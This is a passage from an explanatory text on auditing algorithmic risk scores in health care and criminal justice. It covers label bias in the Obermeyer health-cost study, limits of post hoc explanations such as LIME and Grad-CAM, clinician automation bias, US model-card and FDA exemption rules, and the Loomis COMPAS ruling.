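Hospitals can sometimes check the label itself, and one audit that did so found a serious bias in a score that looked fair. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programs, which offer extra nurses and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically flagged a patient for the program, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

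The score didn't use race, and it predicted what it was trained to predict, which was the patient's medical costs in the following year. At any given score, Black and white patients had about the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, for example, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who compared scores with costs would have found no problem with the tool.

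Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health instead. Using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, they counted each patient's active chronic illnesses. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had 4.8 on average and white patients had 3.8. This gap arose because about $1,800 less a year is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of illnesses. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore rate Black patients as healthier than they are.

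The number of diagnoses may also be a doubtful label, because people who see doctors less often get fewer diagnoses. This would probably hide part of the gap by making Black patients look healthier than they are. The researchers also checked measurements that depend less on a doctor's opinion. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse control of diabetes and more anemia.

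They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label:

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

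Training the model to predict illnesses instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected. The new model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, so which model is more accurate depends on what the program is for. The study is better known for a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which comes from a simulation rather than a retrained model. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin.

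The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When it worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with costs, the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

COMPAS is roughly calibrated for rearrest, as the health score was for costs, but neither result shows that the label, rearrest or cost, means the same thing in both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues could use blood tests to check this for costs, while an auditor of COMPAS has no comparable measure for rearrest.

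### Small groups and missing records

An audit that finds no gap may have been too small to detect one. Suppose a sepsis model catches 35 of 50 cases in one group of 1,000 patients and 30 of 50 in another group of the same size. Its sensitivity is 70% in the first group and 60% in the second, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 points in the second group's favor to 29 points in the first's. Although the audit covered 2,000 people, we can't tell which group the model serves better, because only the 100 with sepsis count toward this comparison.

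Roy and colleagues tested audit methods on synthetic patients, where they knew the true gaps between groups. They grouped the patients in 15 ways, such as by income or insurance, and counted how often each grouping produced a statistically significant gap. The count correlated more strongly with the gap's size relative to the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect in those groups (a rank correlation of 0.78) than with its raw size (0.56). The smallest detectable gap is larger when the smaller group contains few people with the outcome, so an audit can easily miss a serious gap that affects a small group, such as older women without insurance. The researchers also tested a method for finding the cause of a gap, which classified all 144 cases correctly when they specified which inputs might stand in for group membership. When they specified the wrong inputs, the method detected none of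 the 48 biased models, and its report contained no sign of the error.

Testing many groups raises the risk of finding a gap by chance. An auditor who makes 15 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level has about a 54% chance of finding at least one gap where none exists. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) therefore recommends that audits report their statistical power and correct for the number of comparisons. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes another approach, in which a computer searches for the groups a model serves badly and then checks on separate data whether the gaps reappear.

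Sometimes an audit can't compare error rates between groups because the data are missing. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) validated the PSA, the pretrial score tested in Dane County, for the courts of New Mexico. By then, 12 of the state's 13 judicial districts had introduced it. Race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of the sample, so they couldn't compare groups by race. Poor jail records also forced them to drop most cases, leaving 10,872 of 53,268. The scores did predict behavior in the remaining cases. About 90% of defendants in the lowest risk category came to court, compared with 48.5% in the highest. Severson and colleagues recommended that the courts keep using the PSA and collect better data. An earlier study in the county that includes Albuquerque had found no significant racial differences in accuracy, but that is weak evidence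 about the state's rural and tribal communities.

### What an auditor can get hold of

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that outsiders can assess COMPAS for bias only through its results, because Northpointe withholds the weights. ProPublica could do this because Florida's court and jail records are public. Medical records are confidential, so a reporter couldn't have carried out the health-cost audit. Obermeyer and colleagues had a hospital's cooperation, and they could trace the gap to its cause because they also knew what label the developers had used.

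A California statute quoted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) requires pretrial agencies to publish each tool's inputs and weights. It also requires the state's Judicial Council to publish risk levels every year by race, gender and ZIP code. Risk levels alone would show which groups a tool flags most often, but not how many of those flags were wrong. Agencies must also validate their tools regularly, as Sonoma County (2023) did for the PSA.

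### Gaps that depend on the cutoff

ProPublica repeated its analysis counting only scores of 8 or more as a flag, and the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap between the two rates shrank from 21 percentage points to 11, but the Black rate was now three times the white rate, up from about twice. A vendor citing the difference and a critic citing the ratio could both be truthful and leave opposite impressions.

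An extreme cutoff can remove the disparity that either side objects to. If COMPAS flagged everyone, the false positive rate would be 100% in both groups, and ProPublica would have found no gap. The positive predictive values would then equal the base rates, 51% and 39%, so predictive parity would fail. Chouldechova found that unequal error rates persisted across the range of cutoffs she examined, so ProPublica's result didn't depend on its cutoff of 5. An auditor should still report results at the cutoff used in practice and at a few others.

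### Auditing the decision as well as the score

Most audits of pretrial tools examine only the score. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which publishes guidance on the PSA, summarizes a study in Fulton County, Georgia, that found no evidence of predictive bias by race or sex. This kind of finding addresses Northpointe's question of whether a score predicts equally well for each group, but not ProPublica's question of whether error rates differ between groups. It also provides little information about what happens to defendants. Each jurisdiction uses its own rules to turn PSA scores into recommendations, so two counties with identical scores could recommend cash bail at different cutoffs and end up with different racial gaps.

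Judges can then override the recommendation. If they did so more often to detain Black defendants than white ones, an audit of the scores would not detect the disparity. In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) advised the county to clarify its rules for overrides and monitor how they affect decisions. They also called for another validation with a more representative sample.

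Obermeyer and colleagues did track which patients entered the program. Doctors made the final choice for most patients, and might have noticed that some Black patients were sicker than their scores suggested. Of the patients who entered, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same score, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

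## Added explanations, documentation and human review in the clinic

The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' audit might have corrected more of the health-cost score's bias if someone had reminded them that it predicted costs. Developers and regulators have tried several ways to give clinicians this kind of help with models that nobody can fully explain. A developer can attach a short explanation to each output or publish a fact sheet about the model, and a hospital can have a clinician review each recommendation before anyone acts on it.

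### Explaining one output with a simpler formula

A *post hoc explanation* is an account of an output that a second method produces afterwards. One of the best-known methods is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. It works without any access to the inside of the model. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple formula to the model's answers. It chooses the formula *g* that gives

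arg min over g of Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here *f*(*z*) is the opaque model's output for an altered copy *z*, and *g*(*z*) is the simple formula's output for the same copy. The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies that resemble the original case, and Ω(*g*) penalizes long formulas.

Suppose an opaque model gives a patient with a fever and a high lactate level a 70% risk of sepsis. LIME switches these two findings on and off and fits a sum of separate contributions:

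| Fever | High lactate | Weight | Model's risk | Simple formula's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 70% | 66% |
| Yes | No | ½ | 30% | 38% |
| No | Yes | ½ | 30% | 38% |
| No | No | ¼ | 26% | 10% |

The formula starts at 10 and adds 28 points for each finding, so the nurse's screen would show that fever and lactate contributed 28 points each. This is partly right, because both findings raise the patient's risk. But the model responds mainly to their combination, which a sum of separate contributions can't express. A fever alone raises the model's risk estimate by only 4 points. If LIME gave all four rows equal weight, the contributions would drop to 22 points each, although neither the model nor the patient had changed.

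For X-rays, the explanation is usually a heat map. A network that reads images contains many pattern detectors, each of which produces a coarse grid showing where its pattern appears. A common method called Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for pneumonia, say, would rise if each detector responded slightly more strongly. It uses these numbers as weights and adds up the grids:

heat at (i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

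Here *A*ₖ is the grid from detector *k*, and αₖ is the detector's weight. Software then lays the result over the X-ray, with the highest values in red.

### Objections to approximate explanations

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes post hoc explanations from interpretable models, in which the formula that people read also makes the prediction. With a post hoc explanation, a black box makes the prediction and a simple formula only imitates it, so the reasons the formula gives may not be the ones that produced the output. Babic and colleagues think this gives clinicians "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works.

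They also complain that explanations can be unstable. Changing a few pixels in an image may produce a very different explanation, and even an expert may be unable to justify the difference. They do not expect explanations to help much after an accident either. An investigator asking why a model failed would be studying an imitation of it, and a modern system may contain several black boxes, each with its own partial explanation.

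Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam make a related objection to heat maps in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A red patch shows which part of the image influenced the network's output, but not which feature in that part mattered. If the patch covers part of a lung, the feature may be fluid, the edge of the heart or a texture that means nothing to a doctor. The doctor has to guess, and she is likely to assume it was the feature she would have looked for herself.

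These objections are hard to meet by checking whether an explanation is correct. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, point out that there is usually nothing to check it against, since a known correct explanation would make the method unnecessary. They propose looking for agreement between several methods instead. Because methods can agree and all be wrong, Schuster and Boge first require each method to give consistent explanations across relevant variations in how it is used. By this standard, the LIME example looks doubtful, because the contributions depended on the choice of weights.

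*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in the *Hastings Center Report*, accepts that these explanations are approximations but argues that they can still improve a clinician's functional understanding of a model, make the clinician and the model more accurate together, and help the clinician justify her decision. The first claim seems right. In the LIME example, the nurse learns that lactate matters, so she can check whether the laboratory tested the right patient's blood, even without knowing exactly how much lactate contributed. The third claim is harder to accept if the explanation misstates why the model produced the output, because a doctor who gives a patient the wrong reason hasn't justified her decision.

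### Clinicians with a sound model and a biased one

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2023, tested whether explanations make clinicians more accurate. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states short written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases without the model, then six more with its estimates. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw heat maps meant to explain those estimates.

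In three of the six cases, the estimates came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. The table shows how this changed.

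| Model | Heat map | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | No | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Sound | Yes | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding heat maps recovered about 2 of those points, with a confidence interval from about 3 points worse to 7 points better. The heat maps may have helped a little, but even the best result in that range would leave more than a third of the loss. The cases came from real patients' records, but the clinicians were answering an online survey rather than treating anyone, and they had no time to get used to the model. On a real ward they might be more careful, or they might be busier and check less.

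Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, tested two ways of explaining a decision aid's advice to 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. Some physicians saw the important region marked on the X-ray, and others saw similar X-rays from past cases. When the advice was right, physicians shown the marked region were correct 93% of the time and the others 85%. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 24% and 26%. Marking the region apparently helped physicians accept good advice but not reject bad advice.

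These results give some support to those who defend explanations. If the advice were right in 90% of cases, physicians shown the marked region would be correct about 86% of the time, compared with 79% for the others. But the benefit depends on the model being right most of the time, which the explanation can't establish.

Evidence from hospital work is thin. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, screened 8,226 papers and found 82 suitable user studies of explanations from real models. Of the health papers they rejected, 84 had no user evaluation and 18 had tested people who lacked the relevant knowledge. They conclude that researchers haven't sufficiently validated the practical value of explanations in real settings.

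Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask for clinical trials of higher-risk tools instead of explanations. They also suggest letting users change the inputs to see how the output changes, as in the counterfactual tests described earlier. They make an exception for decisions about who gets a scarce resource, such as a dialysis machine. For these decisions, they want an interpretable model from the start, even if it is less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure as well as a good prediction.

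### What a fact sheet contains

A fact sheet describes the model as a whole, so it avoids the problem of explaining individual outputs. US rules have required one since January 2025 for predictive tools supplied with certified health record software. According to the National Law Review, more than 96% of US hospitals use certified software. Many people call the sheet a model card, and the rules call its entries "source attributes". The California Attorney General (2026) compares the sheet to a nutrition label.

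HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of what a tool's documentation must include: the tool's developer and funder, its output, its intended and unsuitable uses, a description of the training and test data, and whether the tool uses demographic or social information. The software must make all this available to users in plain language, if only through a link. Nonalgorithmic's blog post about the rules, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), gives a total of 31 attributes, including known risks, validation results and plans for monitoring.

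Such a sheet can reveal a mismatch between what a tool predicts and what it is used for. If the sheet for the health-cost algorithm had listed "next year's medical costs" as the output and "choosing patients who need extra care" as the intended use, a careful reader could have asked whether these were the same thing, without knowing anything about the model's internal workings. An explanation of a single score might have listed the patient's past hospital bills and seemed reasonable.

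A fact sheet is much weaker as evidence of accuracy, because the developer writes it. A sheet with Epic's own figures for version 1 of its sepsis model would have been truthful, but it would not have shown that the model was much less accurate in Michigan. If the sheet had also explained that Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis, a hospital could have guessed that the figures were too good. Many hospitals also tune the model on their own patients, so even a truthful sheet may describe a different model from the one they use.

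### The repeal of the US fact-sheet requirement

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that certifies health record software, has decided to abolish the model-card requirements. Its proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed them along with 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria. ONC later scaled back the plan, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. The final rule of October 26, 2026 removes only 14 criteria, but it still drops the model-card requirements. According to Nonalgorithmic, they end on December 28, 2026, together with a duty on developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

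ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the sheets while caring for patients, that compliance was expensive, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal. Some of them argued that the sheets' real readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety.

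This objection is strong. A description of the training data is useful to a committee deciding whether to install the alert, but not to a nurse with a deteriorating patient. Counting how often clinicians open the sheet therefore measures the wrong thing. It would be more useful to know whether committees choose better tools when they have the sheets.

Hospitals can still ask for the information. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requiring a new sheet with every update. A large hospital system may be able to insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and probably fewer people who could interpret the sheets.

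### Whether clinicians catch the errors

An explanation or a fact sheet can't correct a mistake unless somebody acts on it. Hospitals usually leave this to the clinician, who is supposed to notice when the model is wrong. Her review fails if she *overrelies* on the model, meaning she follows a wrong output when her own judgment would have been right. The biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment caused this kind of overreliance.

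Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by a decision aid's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right in 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct and in 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

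Training people about AI may not solve the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but the researchers had planted errors in three of them for half of the physicians. The physicians given the errors scored 73% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85%. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so the training may still have done some good.

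Clinicians' own worries fit these results. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians, who regarded clinical judgment as the best protection against a model's mistakes but feared that they or their colleagues would default to the AI's decision in a busy hospital. Mansi and Riedl add that physicians may follow the model against their own judgment if they expect legal blame for ignoring it, but may ignore it altogether if they expect blame whatever happens.

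*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* identifies a deeper problem with asking clinicians both to trust a tool and to examine its explanations. On the paper's account of trust, people who trust something stop asking whether it is reliable, but they need to keep asking to benefit from an explanation. One remedy the paper suggests is to give the two tasks to different people. This looks practical for decisions that can wait a day, but much less so for an overnight sepsis alert.

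Medicare divides the work in a similar way in its trial of AI-assisted prior authorization, in which software helps decide whether Medicare will cover a treatment before the patient gets it. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic. The reviewers reversed about 58% of the outputs that weren't approvals (22 of every 38). They clearly weren't just agreeing with the software, though these figures don't show that they were right. Reviewing requests was their job, whereas a nurse has to fit reviewing in between other tasks.

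Even a perfect reviewer can miss errors if the tool gives her nothing to review. Version 1 of Epic's model, for example, raised no alert for two-thirds of the Michigan patients who developed sepsis, so nurses had no explanation or recommendation to check for these patients. They could catch the missed cases only by monitoring patients independently of the model.

### The exemption for software that clinicians can review

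US law treats the clinician's ability to review a recommendation as a reason not to regulate the software that makes it. Software that helps diagnose or treat patients may count as a medical device, and the maker may then need permission from the FDA before selling it. But a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that meets four criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

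- It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or published guidelines.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct her judgment.
- It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker doesn't intend her to rely primarily on it.

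Any network that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, so adding a heat map can't make it exempt. The fourth criterion matters most for models that work from the patient's chart.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker describe the intended patients, the required inputs and how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The description should cover the data and the results of validation studies, in enough detail for a clinician to judge whether they apply to her patients. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for each patient. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that makers have always found this criterion difficult, partly because they don't know how much they can explain without revealing trade secrets.

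The FDA's list overlaps a good deal with the fact sheet that ONC is abolishing. Nonalgorithmic predicts that the nondiscrimination rule will be the only federal protection left for tools outside FDA device review. That is slightly too pessimistic, since a maker who wants the exemption still has a reason to supply much of the same information. But the list is only a recommendation, and exempt software doesn't go through FDA review before it reaches hospitals.

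The guidance doesn't extend the exemption to urgent decisions, because the clinician would have no time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. It also warns that people in a hurry defer more to automated systems, either by following bad advice or by failing to act because nothing prompted them. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The same software would remain a regulated device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. By this reasoning, a sepsis alert that calls a nurse to the bedside should be a device too.

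### Whether review can replace evidence

The exemption makes good sense for some software. One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for kidney failure by matching the patient's record to practice guidelines. A kidney specialist can open the guideline and check whether the software applied it correctly. She could also have reached the same recommendation from the guideline without the software.

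A doctor using a machine-learning risk score can check that the inputs are right and that the patients in the validation study resemble hers. But she can't check how the inputs led to the score, so she relies on the maker's own account of its tests. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, this is extrinsic trust. No independent expert has to examine the evidence before she relies on it. Clinicians at Duke told Sandhu and colleagues that they couldn't assess whether Sepsis Watch was valid, so they would be in a poor position to do the FDA's work themselves.

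How the law treats the software also depends on what the maker intends it to make possible. The maker doesn't have to show that clinicians review the recommendations, or that they catch errors when they do. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether their design meets the fourth criterion, but it doesn't require all developers to do so.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, *c* the share of these in which the clinician still decides correctly, and *s* the share of the tool's correct outputs that she wrongly rejects. The share of wrong decisions is then

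e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

Suppose a clinician working alone is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and with the tool she wrongly rejects 5% of its correct outputs. If the tool's wrong outputs never influence her, she will decide correctly in 80% of the cases where it is wrong, just as she does without it. If she overrelies on it as much as the least experienced radiologists in the mammogram study seemed to, she may decide correctly in 20% of those cases.

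| Tool wrong in | Wrong decisions per 100, clinician catches 80% of errors | Wrong decisions per 100, clinician catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases in 100 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 30 cases in 100 | 9.5 | 27.5 |

A good tool helps either clinician, but the second makes fewer mistakes with the tool than alone only if it is wrong in fewer than 20 cases out of 100, her own error rate. With a less accurate tool she makes more mistakes, so her review gives patients no protection against it. To know whether an exempt tool is safe, a hospital needs good evidence about the tool's accuracy or about how well clinicians catch its mistakes. The exemption doesn't require the maker to submit either kind of evidence to the FDA before selling the software.

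The exemption may remove less protection than it seems to, because the usual requirements for devices are also modest. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that the FDA had cleared most AI devices because they were substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, usually without requiring a clinical trial. Putting every risk score through that process wouldn't necessarily show how often clinicians notice the scores' mistakes. Before a score affects any patient's treatment, its maker could measure this directly by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones, as Jabbour and colleagues did in an online survey.

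## Warnings, disclosure and the right to contest in court

A doctor who doubts a risk score can order another test, but Loomis could only ask for a new sentencing hearing. He did so, arguing that the judge's use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. The judge had sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

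### The ruling in Loomis

Loomis argued that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check his scores because Northpointe kept its method secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge imposed a death sentence partly because of information that the defendant's lawyer hadn't seen. The US Supreme Court overturned that sentence, and the objection in its lead opinion was that the defendant had had no opportunity to "deny or explain" the information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the judge, so he could correct the recorded answers and argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong.

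This is only a partial answer, because he could deny a recorded arrest but couldn't explain a high score without knowing what had raised it. The court also had mixed evidence about accuracy. A New York study had found the tool satisfactory. In California, researchers reported in 2007 that there was no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found that the scale for general reoffending met the conventional standard but the scale for violence didn't. The court said it couldn't evaluate this research. It therefore approved the scores without an explanation of them or a test on Wisconsin defendants, which London and Durán wouldn't have accepted either.

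Loomis also claimed a right to an individualized sentence. The court agreed that letting a score decide the sentence would be a problem, because COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not high-risk individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department gives the example of a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision. He will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never committed a violent offense. The department expects its staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

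Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took his gender into account, though the two sides disagreed about how it did so. Loomis thought the tool treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that it assessed men and women in the same way and then ranked each person against others of the same gender. If being male added points, Loomis's gender counted against him. But if men tend to have higher raw scores, ranking him only among men would have put him lower than ranking him among everyone. The court didn't settle which account was right. It held that using gender was acceptable because a tool that ignores it will misclassify both men and women. That is a good reason to take gender into account somehow, but it doesn't show that the tool's actual method, which the court never established, makes the scores more accurate.

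The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must also state other factors that independently support the sentence, as Loomis's judge had done.

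These limits are hard to apply. The court says that scores mustn't determine whether an offender goes to prison, but it lets judges use them as one factor in assessing whether supervision in the community would be safe. A judge who decides that it wouldn't be will normally send the offender to prison. Judges must also give other reasons for the sentence, which is easy because every offender has committed a crime and many have a record. If those reasons would have led to the same sentence anyway, the judge didn't need the score. Otherwise, the score affected the outcome, and the defendant had good reason to want to contest it.

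### What the warnings leave out

The court also required written warnings in every presentence report that contains COMPAS scores. A judge who opens such a report should learn that:

- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
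- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study in Wisconsin, and risk tools need constant monitoring and re-norming.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warnings were accurate, and the court wanted them updated as new research appeared. The last warning gives a judge a clear reason not to base the length of a sentence on a score, but the others are much harder to act on.

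Suppose a Black defendant has a COMPAS score of 8. The judge has read that COMPAS may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk, but she doesn't know how much to lower the score, if at all. In ProPublica's data, Black defendants who were not rearrested were more likely than white ones to have been flagged, but flagged defendants of both races were rearrested at similar rates. Those data give her no reason to lower the score if she wants to predict rearrest. She does have a reason if she thinks the police catch a larger share of Black offenders than of white ones, but she still doesn't know how much to lower it.

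The warning about the missing Wisconsin study doesn't indicate whether the scores are likely to be too high or too low for Wisconsin. Every report carries the same warnings, so a judge can't use them to tell which defendants' scores are misleading.

A local validation study would allow a more useful warning. Suppose that 60% of people with a score of 8 are rearrested nationally, but researchers follow 400 Wisconsin defendants with that score and find that 180 were rearrested. The warning could then include the local rate of about 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 50%. The judge would know that the national figure is too high for Wisconsin and roughly by how much, though the correction would be the same for all 400 defendants.

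*Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, argues that risk tools should give judges this kind of figure. It cites evidence that mock jurors who see a label such as "high risk" greatly overestimate the probability behind it. It also criticizes many tools for not distinguishing felony from misdemeanor arrests, although a judge deciding on bail has to consider how serious the danger is. Its most useful proposal is that a tool should warn judges about a particular defendant by reporting greater uncertainty when he has an unusual record and the training data contain few people like him.

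Even a warning that states a tool's accuracy as a number may reduce people's reliance on the tool less than it should. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people made decisions with a model's help. Those told that the model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told that it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time. In some cases, the participants would have agreed with the model without seeing its output. They were also laypeople doing online tasks, and judges might pay more attention to the figures.

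### What a defendant may need besides accuracy

Buijsman distinguishes two kinds of argument about explanations. *Outcome-based* arguments hold that a procedure is justified if it leads to the right result often enough. He thinks that London argues this way, and that Durán and Jongsma do too. *Procedural* arguments hold that people may also be owed a say in decisions about them, even if it wouldn't change the result.

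Buijsman thinks that outcome-based arguments favor explanations too, because users have to know when to reject a tool's output, and somebody has to find and correct its mistakes. In a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of an AI system. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. The study shows that a more accurate tool doesn't guarantee better decisions, but it doesn't show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman acknowledges that in most experiments, the usual kinds of explanation improved people's performance little or not at all. The stronger case for explanations in court rests on what a defendant needs to answer the evidence against him.

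A defendant needs to be able to correct errors of fact. Loomis could do this for the 21 answers in his report. One of them recorded four new charges or arrests while he was on probation. If prosecutors had later dropped two of the charges, the answer would still be correct, so he would have to argue that a dropped charge shouldn't count, or should count for less.

A defendant can challenge a factor's relevance to sentencing even if it predicts reoffending well. Loomis challenged the use of gender this way, citing *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had offered statistics in support of the law, but the Court held that loose generalizations about groups couldn't justify it. The Wisconsin court didn't have to decide whether the same principle applies to COMPAS, because Loomis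 had claimed a violation of due process and not of equal protection. A validation study couldn't have decided it either, because Loomis objected to a court using gender even if it improves the predictions.

A defendant also has an interest in being judged as an individual. It is reasonable to let him tell the judge about facts the tool has missed, but not to require her to ignore what she knows about other people, since her own hunches about who will reoffend come from earlier cases. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, judges should be open to such facts, but his lawyer has to know which facts the tool has missed. Suppose he has just found a steady job. The judge should probably lower her estimate of his risk if the tool ignores employment, but if the tool already counts it, she would be counting the job twice. His lawyer needs a complete list of the tool's inputs, but not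 their weights, to argue this point.

Lastly, the defendant has an interest in being able to challenge the court's reasons. Wisconsin judges must explain their sentences, and a higher court can overturn a sentence that depends on an irrelevant or improper factor. He can dispute the number or describe the circumstances if a judge says he is dangerous because he has broken the terms of his supervision five times. But if the judge's reason is that COMPAS rates him high-risk, he can dispute only COMPAS.

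The opinion piece compares an opaque tool to an accuser the defendant can't face and a witness he can't cross-examine. The comparison fits a trial better than a sentencing hearing, where Wisconsin's rules of evidence don't apply. The piece calls for a description of the tool's mathematics and logic that judges and defendants can follow, and for enough access to let outsiders test the developer's claims, but it doesn't insist on publishing the source code.

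### Whether the explanation has to be true

Methods such as LIME can give a defendant an explanation that sounds sensible but misstates how the tool reached its score. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, show that whether this matters depends on why we want people to be able to contest a score. They compare four theories of fair procedure:

| Theory | Purpose of contesting a score | Is a plausible but inaccurate explanation enough? |
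|---|---|---|
| Law and economics | To reduce the combined cost of mistakes and procedures | No, because it doesn't help anyone find mistakes |
| Ronald Dworkin's theory of rights | To protect each person's right to a correct decision | No, for the same reason |
| Dignitarian | To let a rational person take part in the argument | Possibly, if it gives him reasons to discuss |
| Relational | To treat people as equals whom the court listens to | Possibly, if he can understand it |

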